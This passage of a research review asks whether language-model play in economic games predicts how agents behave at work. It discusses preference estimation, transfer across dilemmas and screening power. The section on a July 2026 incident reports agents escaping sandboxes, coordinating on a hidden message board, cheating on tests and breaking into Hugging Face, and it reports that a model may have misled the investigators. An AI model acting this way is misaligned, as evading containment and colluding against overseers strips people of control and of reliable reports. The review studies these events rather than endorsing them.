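| Collective risk | Tokens given | If the two players together give too little, they may lose part of what they kept that round |
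| Common-pool resource | Effort spent drawing on a shared stock | Returns fall as total effort rises, and the stock collapses if it runs too low |

Choices also changed an environmental score that the players saw but that never counted towards their earnings. In some public goods games, giving helped the partner but harmed the environment. The prompt included the partner's rule, such as always giving 5 or copying the model's last move, so the model didn't have to guess what the partner would do.

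Abels and colleagues drew 500 scenarios for each dilemma, varying the number of rounds, the payoffs, the partner's rule and any head start one player had. The models played 100 of these ten times each and the rest once. They played with no persona, as a control, and with each of 24 personas, which were short instructions about what to value. One persona told the model to care only about its own material outcome, another to care only about the environment, and another to make the gap between its own outcome and other people's as large as possible. The models played 315,000 games in total, before the researchers discarded invalid answers.

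### A score for outcomes and a rule for choosing

Abels and colleagues' preference-behaviour model has two parts. The first is a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. If *X* is the player's total earnings, *Y* the partner's and *E* the environmental score, the utility is

*U* = [*m*((1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*) − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *eE*] / 10.

The weight *m* measures how much money matters, and the altruism weight *a* is the share of *m* that goes to the partner's money. With *a* = 0 only the player's own earnings count, and with *a* = 0.5 a token counts the same whoever gets it. The player dislikes a gap in earnings if *q* is positive and likes one if *q* is negative. Unlike the Fehr–Schmidt formula, this one gives the same weight to being behind and being ahead. The weight *e* measures how much the environment matters. The absolute values of *m*, *q* and *e* add up to 1, so each is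 a relative priority.

The second part turns these scores into choices and allows for five kinds of imperfection.

- *Precision*, *β*, measures how reliably the player picks higher-scoring options. The probability of an option is proportional to e raised to the power of *β* times its value, so at *β* = 0 every option is equally likely.
- *Discounting*, *δ*, shrinks the value of later rounds.
- *Short planning*, *ω*, is the probability that the player considers only the current round.
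- *Repetition*, *b*, makes the previous number more likely, or less likely if *b* is negative.
- *Lapses*, *ε*, are the share of choices that the player makes at random.

If *F* is an option's probability when the player looks ahead to the last round, and *N* its probability when she considers only the current one, the chance of choosing it is

*P* = (1 − *ε*)[(1 − *ω*)*F* + *ωN*] + *ε*/11,

where 11 is the number of options.

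### One public-goods decision

Suppose each token given returns 0.5 to the giver and 0.7 to the partner. Giving one token costs the giver 0.5 and earns the partner 0.7. If the player ignores inequality and the environment, giving pays when

0.7*a* > 0.5(1 − *a*), so when *a* > 0.5 / 1.2, or about 0.42.

The table compares a player who always picks the best option with one whose precision is 20 and who makes no other errors.

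| Altruism weight | Gain from giving one token | Perfect player gives | Player with precision 20 gives, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.38 | −0.04 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 0.46 | +0.05 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 0.50 | +0.10 | 10 | 6.9 |

A measurement error that moves the altruism weight from 0.38 to 0.46 changes the prediction for the perfect player from giving nothing to giving everything. For the imprecise player, the same error changes the prediction by about two tokens. Forecasts that allow for imprecision are therefore less sensitive to measurement error, but less informative about any single choice.

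The example also shows how errors can be mistaken for preferences. A player who picks numbers at random gives 5 tokens on average. A researcher who assumed the player made no errors could explain this only by an altruism weight of almost exactly 0.42, at which the player is indifferent to how much she gives. The researcher would conclude that the player cared considerably about the partner, even though the choices didn't depend on payoffs.

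Planning causes a similar confusion. Suppose the game has two rounds and the partner copies the player's last move. A selfish player who gives a token in the first round loses 0.5 and gets back 0.7 in the second, so she should give everything in the first round and nothing in the second. A researcher who looked only at the first round would infer an altruism weight above 0.42. If the player discounts the second round by more than about 29%, she keeps her tokens in both rounds. A researcher who assumed that she planned perfectly could not explain this with any altruism weight, because giving in the first round leaves both players better off.

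Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences and imperfections together, using Bayesian statistics. They start from a *prior*, which states how plausible each set of values is before seeing any data. Their prior treats all combinations of preferences as equally plausible and assumes that large errors are unlikely. For each candidate set of values, they calculate the probability of every choice the model made, such as 30% for a contribution of 4 tokens, and multiply these probabilities together. Combining the result with the prior gives a range of plausible values for each weight, which is wide if selfishness and short planning explain the choices equally well. They fit each combination of model, persona and dilemma separately. The elicitation tasks have no later rounds, so for those they need only precision and lapses.

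This makes it less likely that an error is mistaken for a preference, but the researchers acknowledge that there may still be more than one way to separate the two. If the formula leaves out a motive, such as a wish to follow a social norm, its effect would also be attributed to one of the existing weights or errors.

### Generous in the tasks, selfish in the dilemmas

The control condition is the best guide to a model's own inclinations, since the model isn't given a persona that specifies what to value. In this condition, all three models had altruism weights of about one half in the elicitation tasks but close to zero in all three dilemmas. Weights on the environment were high in the tasks, lower in every dilemma, and close to zero in the common-pool game. Inequality mattered little in either setting.

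The difference in altruism is large enough to change the predicted move in most public goods games. The returns in the study ranged from 0.525 to 0.975 for each player. When both players' earnings convert to tokens at the same rate, the altruism weight a player needs to favor giving therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.475, depending on the return. If other concerns are ignored, a player with a weight of one half should give everything in all of these games, and one with a weight near zero should give in almost none.

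To check that the difference showed up in behaviour, Abels and colleagues used the weights fitted to the elicitation tasks to predict choices in each dilemma's final round. Nothing follows that round, so poor planning can't explain a gap between predicted and actual choices. In all nine combinations of model and dilemma, the model earned more for itself than predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where the weights predicted a fairly balanced outcome but the models kept most of the money and left their partners with little. Gemma's gap in that game was smaller.

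The other two dilemmas reveal less about altruism because selfish play often helps the partner too. Suppose the collective-risk target is 10 tokens, the partner gives 4, and missing the target brings a 90% chance of losing everything kept that round. A player who gives 6 keeps 4 for certain, while one who gives nothing keeps 1 on average. A selfish player therefore gives 6, which also protects the tokens her partner kept.

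The mismatch does not show which measurement is closer to how a model would treat others elsewhere, because the tasks and dilemmas differ in more than the presence of a second player. Ten of the tasks are published instruments, so a model may recognise them as tests of generosity and answer accordingly. Abels and colleagues did not check whether this happened. The dilemmas may instead understate generosity. Their prompts described the partner as following a fixed rule, which makes it look like a program, and people too play differently against a simulated counterpart. The environmental weights are also hard to compare, because a generous choice in most of the environmental tasks sent tokens to an organisation or paid to retire emission permits, while in the dilemmas it changed a number in experimental units.

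### Models told what to value

The personas let the researchers check their method, because 23 of the personas had known target weights and the remaining one was indifferent to everything. The correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. These correlations overstate how well the method works, because the personas include the most extreme weights possible, and a method that could only tell extremes apart would also score well. The table gives the average estimates for several targets.

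| Weight | Intended | Estimated from dilemmas | Estimated from elicitation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Inequality (negative: likes a gap) | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.34 |

The models followed strong instructions well, but the dilemmas barely distinguished between money weights of one third and one half. The estimated weights also varied between dilemmas. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

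The formula may partly explain why the tasks gave a low estimate of the money weight for personas that care only about money. Most of the environmental tasks have no human recipient, so the formula applies the full money weight to every token the player keeps. But one of these personas cares only about other people's money and has no reason to keep anything. If it gives its tokens to the environmental organisation, the formula counts the gift as concern for the environment and lowers the money weight.

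### From one dilemma to another

Abels and colleagues then used the values fitted in one dilemma, unchanged, to predict choices in each of the others, recalculating only the value of each move under the new rules. Three models and six ordered pairs of dilemmas gave 18 transfers. The competing forecast came from a player who had the persona's intended weights and almost always made the best move.

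| What the researchers compared | Transferred fit against the rival |
|---|---|
| How often the likeliest predicted move was the actual one | Better except in Qwen's transfers to the common-pool game and Muse's from the common-pool to the public goods game |
| Probability given to the actual move | Better in every transfer |
| How far the predicted numbers were from the actual one | Better in every transfer |
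| Whether moves occurred as often as predicted | Better except from the common-pool to the public goods game |
| Resulting payoffs and environmental score | Better in most transfers, worse in every one from the common-pool to the public goods game |

The rival predictor was easy to beat on the second measure because, as the researchers point out, it gives almost no probability to any move but the best one, so a single unexpected choice sharply worsens its score. The first measure is fairer, and the improvement on it was less uniform. Preferences measured in the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in the other two games, perhaps because it shares features with both.

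Estimates from one dilemma generally correlated with estimates from another about as well as the intended weights did, and sometimes better. The elicited weights on money and the environment usually correlated less strongly. For altruism, all three correlated about equally well.

The two tests used different conditions, so these results don't show that play in another dilemma predicts choices where elicitation fails. Elicitation fails most clearly in the control condition, where the models weren't told what to value. The 18 transfers used only personas, which repeat the same instruction in both dilemmas, so any model that follows instructions should be somewhat consistent. In the control condition, the best evidence of consistency is that altruism came out near zero in all three dilemmas.

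### A preference or a shared habit

A fit could also predict choices in another game because a model approaches similar games in the same way. All three dilemmas had the same endowment and range of numbers, a scripted partner with a stated rule, and a story about a community. The transferred values included the tendencies to repeat a number and to choose at random, which are habits rather than preferences. The transfer comparison does not include a forecast built only from such habits, which would have shown how much of the success they explain.

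The common-pool game shows that the models weren't simply favoring certain numbers. A selfish player gives 0 in most of the public goods games. In one version of the common-pool game, each unit of effort stops being profitable once total effort reaches 18. If the partner's effort is 5, a selfish player in a single round earns most with an effort of 6 or 7. A model that always picked low numbers would look selfish in the public goods games and restrained in the common-pool game. All three models in the control condition had an altruism weight near zero in both, so they must have been responding to the payoffs.

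A subtler pair of habits would fit the results better. The models may treat anything that looks like a strategic game as a problem of maximising their own earnings, and any simple question about sharing as a chance to be generous. Their choices would then be stable within each kind of task but not consistent between the two, as they must be for the elicitation tasks to be useful. A model maximising its earnings would also respond to payoffs, so the first habit is close to a disposition that applies only to games.

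Changing the story would be a direct test, since a weight that reflects a preference should stay about the same. Abels and colleagues used one description of each dilemma and one wording of each persona, which they list as a limitation. It is a serious one, because changing only a persona's layout changed play so much in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Abels and colleagues also used scripted partners and short games, so their results don't show whether a fit would predict play with a partner that adapts.

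### Preferences as incentives

Another way to test an elicited preference is to see whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different animals or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 94.4%.

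The researchers then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other. Language-model judges that couldn't see the outcome preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance.

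The judges could detect differences in effort. They preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged the model to do well. Work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated cause, so models responded to some consequences. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that researchers should not take coherent choices as evidence that preferences affect behaviour elsewhere.

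A null result on the quality of work doesn't show that preferences fail to predict choices. A conscientious translator does the same work whichever charity benefits, but her preferences would show if she had to choose one. Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An elicited preference may therefore predict later choices about the same things better than it predicts effort.

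The answer format also affects how well stated values predict choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. Letting models answer neutrally when stating their values greatly increased the match with their forced choices. When the scenarios also allowed neutral answers, many models gave them, and the correlation fell to about zero or below. A low correlation between two tasks may therefore reflect how a researcher collected the answers, as well as any real inconsistency in the model.

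### Stated beliefs and decisions

A player's move depends on what she expects to happen as well as on what she wants. Abels and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by disclosing the partner's rule. In most situations, though, a model has to form its own expectations, and a researcher may want to ask what they are. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's stated expectations match its decisions. Abels and colleagues cite the study as evidence about preferences, but it measured beliefs, in the form of probabilities.

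The researchers gave GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients in four medical tasks. In one conversation, they asked for the probability that the patient had a condition. In another, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They made no assumption about how each model weighed different kinds of mistakes against each other.

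If a stated probability reflects all the information a model has about a patient, the model's diagnosis should not help predict illness beyond that probability. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first group. If the first group turns out to be ill more often, the model's diagnoses used information that its stated probabilities left out.

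All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often by a small margin. Predicting who was ill from both the stated probability and the decision, rather than from the stated probability alone, reduced the error by about 5% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Decisions usually moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose, and clearly failed to do so in only one combination. For the stronger models, stated probabilities were a useful but incomplete guide to decisions.

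## From games to agents at work

Elicitation tasks, dilemmas and medical cases give a model a short description and a fixed set of answers. An agent at work often has neither. It reads files, writes messages and spends a budget over hours, frequently alongside other agents. To find out whether game play predicts conduct in such a job, researchers have to test the same models in both settings and compare the results. Few have done so, and no published study seems to report a correlation between a model's play in the ultimatum game, the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma and its conduct in a realistic task with other agents.

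The nearest comparison is *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), in which 41 open-weight models played six group games and then worked in research teams.

### The same models in games and in research teams

In each game, ten copies of a model played in two groups of five. The games included a public goods game, a collective-risk dilemma and a common-pool game. In the common-pool game, each player may take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100, and the rest is tripled and split equally among all ten. Each token a player takes earns her 1 but reduces her share of the pool by 0.3, so a selfish player takes 10. If all ten do this, each ends with 10, whereas each would end with 30 if nobody took any. Another version let players pay to fine members of their own group.

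In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. In a group of ten, if everyone chooses 10, each earns 10. If one player chooses 0 instead, the other nine each lose 10. A selfish player who expects the others to choose 10 should also choose 10, so high effort requires confidence in the others but not generosity.

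The O-ring game is named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each player can draw up to 10 units from a shared pool to raise the quality of her work, losing 1 point for each unit. A team's output depends on its members' qualities multiplied together, so output is zero if any member draws nothing. If both teams produce enough, every player receives 20 points.

Copies of one model formed four small teams, which prepared data, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote a report. The data were synthetic, so the researchers knew the right answers. Agents could run code, share files, message other teams and ask them to redo work. The teams shared a budget of $0.50 to $10, and if the money ran out, the report stayed unfinished. GPT-5.4 mini graded the reports from 17,388 runs.

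The table shows how much higher or lower the report scores were, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model whose game score was one standard deviation higher. The researchers adjusted for the other five game scores, the model's size and its results on three ability tests.

| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, weakest-link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contribution, collective-risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
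| Contribution, public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Units drawn, O-ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Tokens taken, common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Tokens taken, common pool with fines | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

The researchers report that every figure except the +0.043 is statistically distinguishable from zero, and they conclude that cooperative profiles "robustly predict" performance. But models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote reports that were graded higher for quality and lower for accuracy and completeness. Only the O-ring score is associated in the same direction with all three grades.

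The O-ring result is also hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues describe the models that drew more units as withdrawing from the joint effort, but players in this game contribute by drawing units. If all ten draw 6, each team's output is 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵, or about 54, which clears the threshold of 50, and each player earns 14. If all ten draw 5, the output is about 23 and each player loses 5. Drawing more than 6 is wasteful, so the models that drew less may have been thriftier, which would help a team on a fixed budget.

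Some models may also just pick high numbers. Several of the smallest, including Qwen3-4B and the smallest Gemma 3, chose close to 10 in the weakest-link game, took close to 10 from the common pool, and gave about 9 tokens a round in the collective-risk game, where 1 from each player would have been enough. These similar answers count as cooperative in one game and greedy in another.

The two common-pool scores have large coefficients with opposite signs. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to models' sensitivity to punishment. A more likely explanation is that the two scores measure nearly the same thing, so a regression can give one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one without changing its predictions much. When the researchers estimated the game scores separately from the report grades, the quality coefficients shrank from +0.651 and −0.520 to +0.418 and −0.261,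 but their sum barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.16.

The intervals around all these figures are too narrow. A model's game scores are the same in every run, so the 3,473 experimental conditions contain only 41 different sets of game scores, but the regression treats the conditions as independent after adjusting for the measured traits. Each model accounts for about 85 conditions. If a fifth of the unexplained variation in grades came from lasting differences between models, the intervals should be about √(1 + 84 × 0.2), or 4.2, times as wide. The O-ring results for quality and completeness would still be statistically significant, but the weakest-link result for accuracy would not.

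The job also measured something different from the games. All the agents were working toward the same report, so none could gain by making the others worse off, and the grades were for the report, not for how the agents treated each other. Kumar and colleagues did look for cooperative and self-interested language in the team discussions, but a model's game play did not predict either kind of language after correction for the number of tests.

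### Longer histories

Most game studies stop after ten rounds or fewer, but an agent on a long job may have a log of hundreds of exchanges. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play four social dilemmas against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. They told the agents that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and varied the number of past rounds the agents could see from 0 to 80.

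In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or above. The table shows three of the steepest falls.

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | With 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |

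When the researchers replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, cooperation largely recovered, so length alone did not cause the decline. In their explanation, one early defection provokes retaliation, and both stay in the record and provoke more retaliation.

GPT-OSS-20B may still follow a stable rule, such as cooperating unless the record contains defections. But it would look like a cooperator to a researcher who gave it two rounds of history and like a defector to one who gave it 80. Researchers therefore can't use a single score to predict how it will behave in a job unless they know what its log will contain.

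### Many agents, each working for someone

An agent at work usually acts for a person or company, its *principal*, whose instructions may matter more than the model's own inclinations. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its games. Its example is a group of AI assistants sharing an online service that slows down for everyone when too many use it heavily. Each assistant serves a different user, and they can't talk to each other.

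The researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to be either selfish or collective-minded. Each model wrote a strategy in plain words and then turned it into a program, which let the researchers run groups of up to 256 agents without querying a model every round. They also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. In larger groups, the population ended up mostly selfish, with low total earnings.

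The payoffs in their public goods game explain part of this. In a group of *n*, a player earns 1 by keeping a point and gets back 2/*n* by contributing it, which is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. The mix of members also varies less by chance in large groups. Some groups of four consist mostly of contributors and earn well, so other users copy them. Groups of 64 all have about the same mix, and the selfish members of each earn the most.

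A model's score when nobody tells it what to value would not have predicted this outcome, which depended on group size and on which instructions users copied. The choice of model still mattered, because Willis and colleagues found large differences between models in how well groups of copies fared. But their agents were simpler than agents at work, because they had only two moves and could not send messages.

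An agent's partners in a job may also be strangers, whereas Liu and colleagues' agents and Kumar and colleagues' teams faced copies of themselves. An agent in a market has to judge whether an unknown seller's agent is honest, careless or instructed to exploit it. A standard game with one unnamed opponent is a poor test of that ability.

### Negotiating in messages

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) gave two models a bargaining task and an auction, with 30 trials of each condition. In the auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 80 can't do better than bid 80. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price she pays if she wins, and it could lose her the item to someone who bids 79.

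One model bid exactly its value in every trial. The other did so in 3.3% of trials and otherwise bid close to its value. In every trial, the item went to the bidder who valued it most. Bidding one's true value is the textbook answer for this auction, so the first model's seemingly better performance may reflect recall. Realistic tasks built around famous mechanisms are therefore open to the same suspicion as the ultimatum game.

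In the bargaining task, agents that could write freely reached a deal in about 97% of trials with one model and 93.3% with the other. Restricting them to a fixed set of message types raised both rates to 100%. The gap between free and structured bargaining looked much larger in an earlier count because the researchers' software had misread some free-form messages as failures. A third task, in which three agents divided goods, succeeded in only 4.2% of trials, too few for the task to be usable.

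Without a list of moves, someone has to decide how to classify each message or action. Classification can go wrong even in games. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier benchmark of seven models, in which the software recorded its own default values as the models' choices whenever it failed to read an answer. The benchmark also used a wrong equilibrium as its target. A job with code, files and free conversation requires many more of these decisions, which leaves more room for error.

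### Simulated markets that create their own results

Several simulations place a dilemma in a richer setting. In GovSim, groups of agents manage a shared resource, and Liu and colleagues cite its 2024 result that most groups of models failed to sustain cooperation. MoralSim studies individual models by adapting the framework to the prisoner's dilemma. Magentic Marketplace simulates a market in which agents represent customers and businesses. A richer setting brings a model's task closer to its real use, but it also gives researchers more design choices that could produce the behaviour they observe.

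In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) found this in their own simulation of hotel bookings, where small Qwen2.5 models played both buyer and seller. They tested two platform rules, one that blocked questions about the buyer's budget and one that stopped sellers from forcing optional extras into the basic price. They measured *welfare*, the sum of the buyer's and seller's gains.

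| Size of model | Gain in welfare from both rules, original version | Gain after the researchers equalised the format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 billion parameters | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 billion parameters | +28.8 | +23.8 |

In the original version, sellers with the rules listed a basic room and separate extras, and a program picked the best extras for the buyer. Sellers without the rules could offer only a single take-it-or-leave-it package. Suppose a room is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the hotel 60, while breakfast is worth 5 and costs 12. A seller that always adds breakfast produces a joint gain of 33 if it has to sell a package, and 40 if the buyer can decline breakfast. The seller makes the same poor choice in both cases, but a researcher comparing the totals would conclude that the rules had improved its conduct.

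Sellers labelled "self-interested" were not necessarily self-interested either. Those pressed hard to make a profit earned 33.8 on average, against 57.5 for sellers with the standard instruction. The sample of three buyers with two runs each is too small to show that pressure lowers profit, but the result leaves it unclear whether the prompt created the intended motive. A scripted seller that did maximise profit took all of the buyers' gains and still produced the highest possible welfare, so a poor joint outcome in a simulated market is not a sign of a selfish agent.

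Random variation between runs added to the problem. The four buyers with the largest single-run gains averaged +229. When Zhu and Chang ran each case three more times, the average fell to +37.6, with an interval that included zero. Half of the variation in this small test came from differences between repeated runs. That much noise in the outcome would weaken its correlation with any game score, even one measured without error.

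### The agents that worked together in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve, in sandboxes meant to keep the agents apart. The agents found a way to communicate, cheated on the tests together, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt's summary (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board in one week. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that their messages and files numbered more than 70,000 and that about 700 agents joined the attack.

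The agents divided up work, and some accepted their own failure on the test to help the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, tried to delay, and then ran an experiment that would make its own attempt fail. Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to a LessWrong discussion of the investigation. The evidence is weaker because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to search the records. They found it unreliable and could not rule out that it had misled them.

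Nobody seems to have published a game score for GPT-5.6 Sol before the incident, but there were scores for its predecessors. In April, Affonso described OpenAI's models as growing less cooperative, though the decline was uneven. GPT-5.2 defected in the single-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues, where almost none of the models' written answers mentioned trust or the common good. Gu and colleagues' Fig scenarios do test covert coordination, and GPT-5.6 Sol was among the players, but the scenarios seem to have come after the incident.

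The April scores would have led us to expect self-interested agents, but the agents in July pooled their work and made sacrifices for each other. This does not clearly show that the scores failed to predict behavior, because the situations differed. Players in a social dilemma compete for points. The agents in July may not have cared which of them beat the test, in which case helping another agent did not conflict with an agent's own goal and the situation was closer to a coordination game. Affonso found that models behave almost alike in such games, so a coordination score could hardly have identified the models most likely to help each other.

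The games also leave out anyone harmed by cooperation. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 also has an outsider who loses 10 points if both players cooperate. Mutual cooperation now gives a total of 6 − 10 = −4, while mutual defection gives 2. A model that always cooperates earns a high score for good conduct in the ordinary game, but would do harm in this one. For the July incident, the useful question was whether a model would join other agents against the people who had set the task, and none of the standard games includes such people.

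A single case can't show how much the models' dispositions contributed, because nobody has run other models through the same tests with the same message board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst. According to METR, Anthropic's agents have also escaped their sandboxes to cheat, even though its large models were the most cooperative in Affonso's games. Logs from many models would let researchers compare incident rates with game scores, if they also recorded how often each model had the opportunity to cheat.

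### How many models a proper test needs

The main obstacle to any such comparison is the small number of models. A correlation between two scores for *n* models is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds *t* / √(*n* − 2 + *t*²), where *t* is the critical value of the t-test for that sample size. For 12 models, *t* is 2.23, so the correlation must exceed 2.23 / √(10 + 4.97), or 0.58.

A study also needs a good chance of finding a relationship that exists. For an 80% chance, the approximate number of models is

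*n* = (2.80 / *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

and *r* is the true correlation. With *r* = 0.5, *z* is 0.549 and *n* is 29.

| Independent models | Smallest significant correlation | True correlation found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 29 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 41 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 85 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The seven-model benchmark originally claimed a correlation between two of its measures, but according to its correction, whether they correlate cannot be determined. Bin Tareaf's SILICA tests cover twelve models, seven of them from the Qwen family.

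Models from one family share training text and methods, so each adds less information than an unrelated model would. Kumar and colleagues' 41 models come from 12 families, an average of 3.4 per family. If models in a family correlate at 0.7 on both the game and the job, the 41 models carry about as much information as 41 / (1 + 2.4 × 0.7 × 0.7), or 19, independent ones. The correlation between game and job would then have to reach about 0.46 to be significant.

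Measurement noise further increases the number of models needed. If the game score and the measure of conduct each have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.35, and detecting it takes about 62 independent models. Fewer than 62 developers may have models that can do the job.

Instead of collecting many models, researchers could get around this by training versions of the same model to differ in one tendency and checking whether behavior in the game and the job changes together. Liu and colleagues did the first half of this with Mistral 7B, but nobody tested the trained model in a job. They trained it on explanations from the public goods game that focused on long-term gains. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points in all four games, three of which it had not trained on. Almost all of the selected explanations ended in cooperation,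 so the training may have taught the model to cooperate as well as to reason about long-term gains. The paper also describes the original Mistral both as a steady cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma and as a model whose cooperation collapses in every game.

With any design, researchers need a job in which agents can gain at each other's expense, and they need to record how the agents behave as well as what they produce. They could measure how much of a shared budget each agent takes, or check whether it passes on information that would help a rival. They should also test the forecast on models they did not use to build it, which Kumar and colleagues did not do. They should adjust for general ability too, because a game score might otherwise only reflect how well a model follows instructions.

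### Games as a cheap screen

A weak predictor can still be useful if it takes little time and compute, and Kumar and colleagues recommend using games to screen models before running team tests that take more of both. They report median reductions of 67-fold in time and 38-fold in tokens. But their median times, 1.5 minutes for all six games and 10.4 minutes for one research run, differ only sevenfold. They consider about 20 repetitions of the games enough for a stable score, and estimate that these take about as long as three research runs.

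Running a model three times on the real job is a strong alternative to testing it with games. If a single run has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75 and correlates at √0.75, or 0.87, with the model's typical performance. Games would have to predict performance better than that to be the better use of half an hour. They could still save time for a company with many different jobs to fill, since it needs to run them only once per model, but only if the same game scores predict success in all of those jobs. Kumar and colleagues' coefficients changed sign even across three grades of the same report.

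A game's value for screening models depends on how strongly game scores correlate with scores on the job. If both scores follow a bell curve and their correlation is *r*, a model in the better half on the game has a probability of ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π of also being in the better half on the job. Studies of people find an average correlation of 0.14, which gives a probability of 54%, compared with 50% by chance. The probability is 60% for a correlation of 0.3 and 67% for 0.5.

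Screening for rare, serious misconduct is even harder. Suppose that five of 100 models would join other agents in an attack, and that a game flags four of those five along with 20% of the harmless models. The game would flag 23 models, 19 of them harmless, and miss one dangerous model. A company might accept 19 false alarms if each led only to closer testing, but it could not assume that every model that passed was safe.

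A screen must also give the same result when nothing important has changed. Han and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report how much a model's cooperation depends on the scale of the payoffs. The same applies to the layout of the prompt and the length of the visible history. A company that tried several settings of each would lose much of the saving.

### Games as probes of one mechanism

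Games are easier to defend as controlled experiments on a single mechanism. A team of research agents that overspends a shared budget might be careless with arithmetic, indifferent to the other teams, or worried that the others will spend the money first. In a common-pool game, a researcher can change only how much the player's withdrawals reduce the others' payoffs, or tell the player in advance what the others will take. In a full job, too many things change at once to isolate one mechanism this way. Camerer defended human experiments on similar grounds.

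For a model, the researcher then has to check that the mechanism also operates in the job. Kumar and colleagues made one such check using an instruction to consider what the other players were thinking. In the games, it moved play closer to the group's best outcome by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same kind of instruction had no detectable effect on the accuracy or quality of the research reports, though it raised completeness by 0.023. The change in the games was small, so a proportionate change in the reports might have been too small to detect.

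Liu and colleagues' result suggests a more specific test. If old defections in the record destroy cooperation, then removing old disputes from the logs of agents that share a budget should make them more willing to leave money for each other. Removing the same amount of neutral text should not have this effect.
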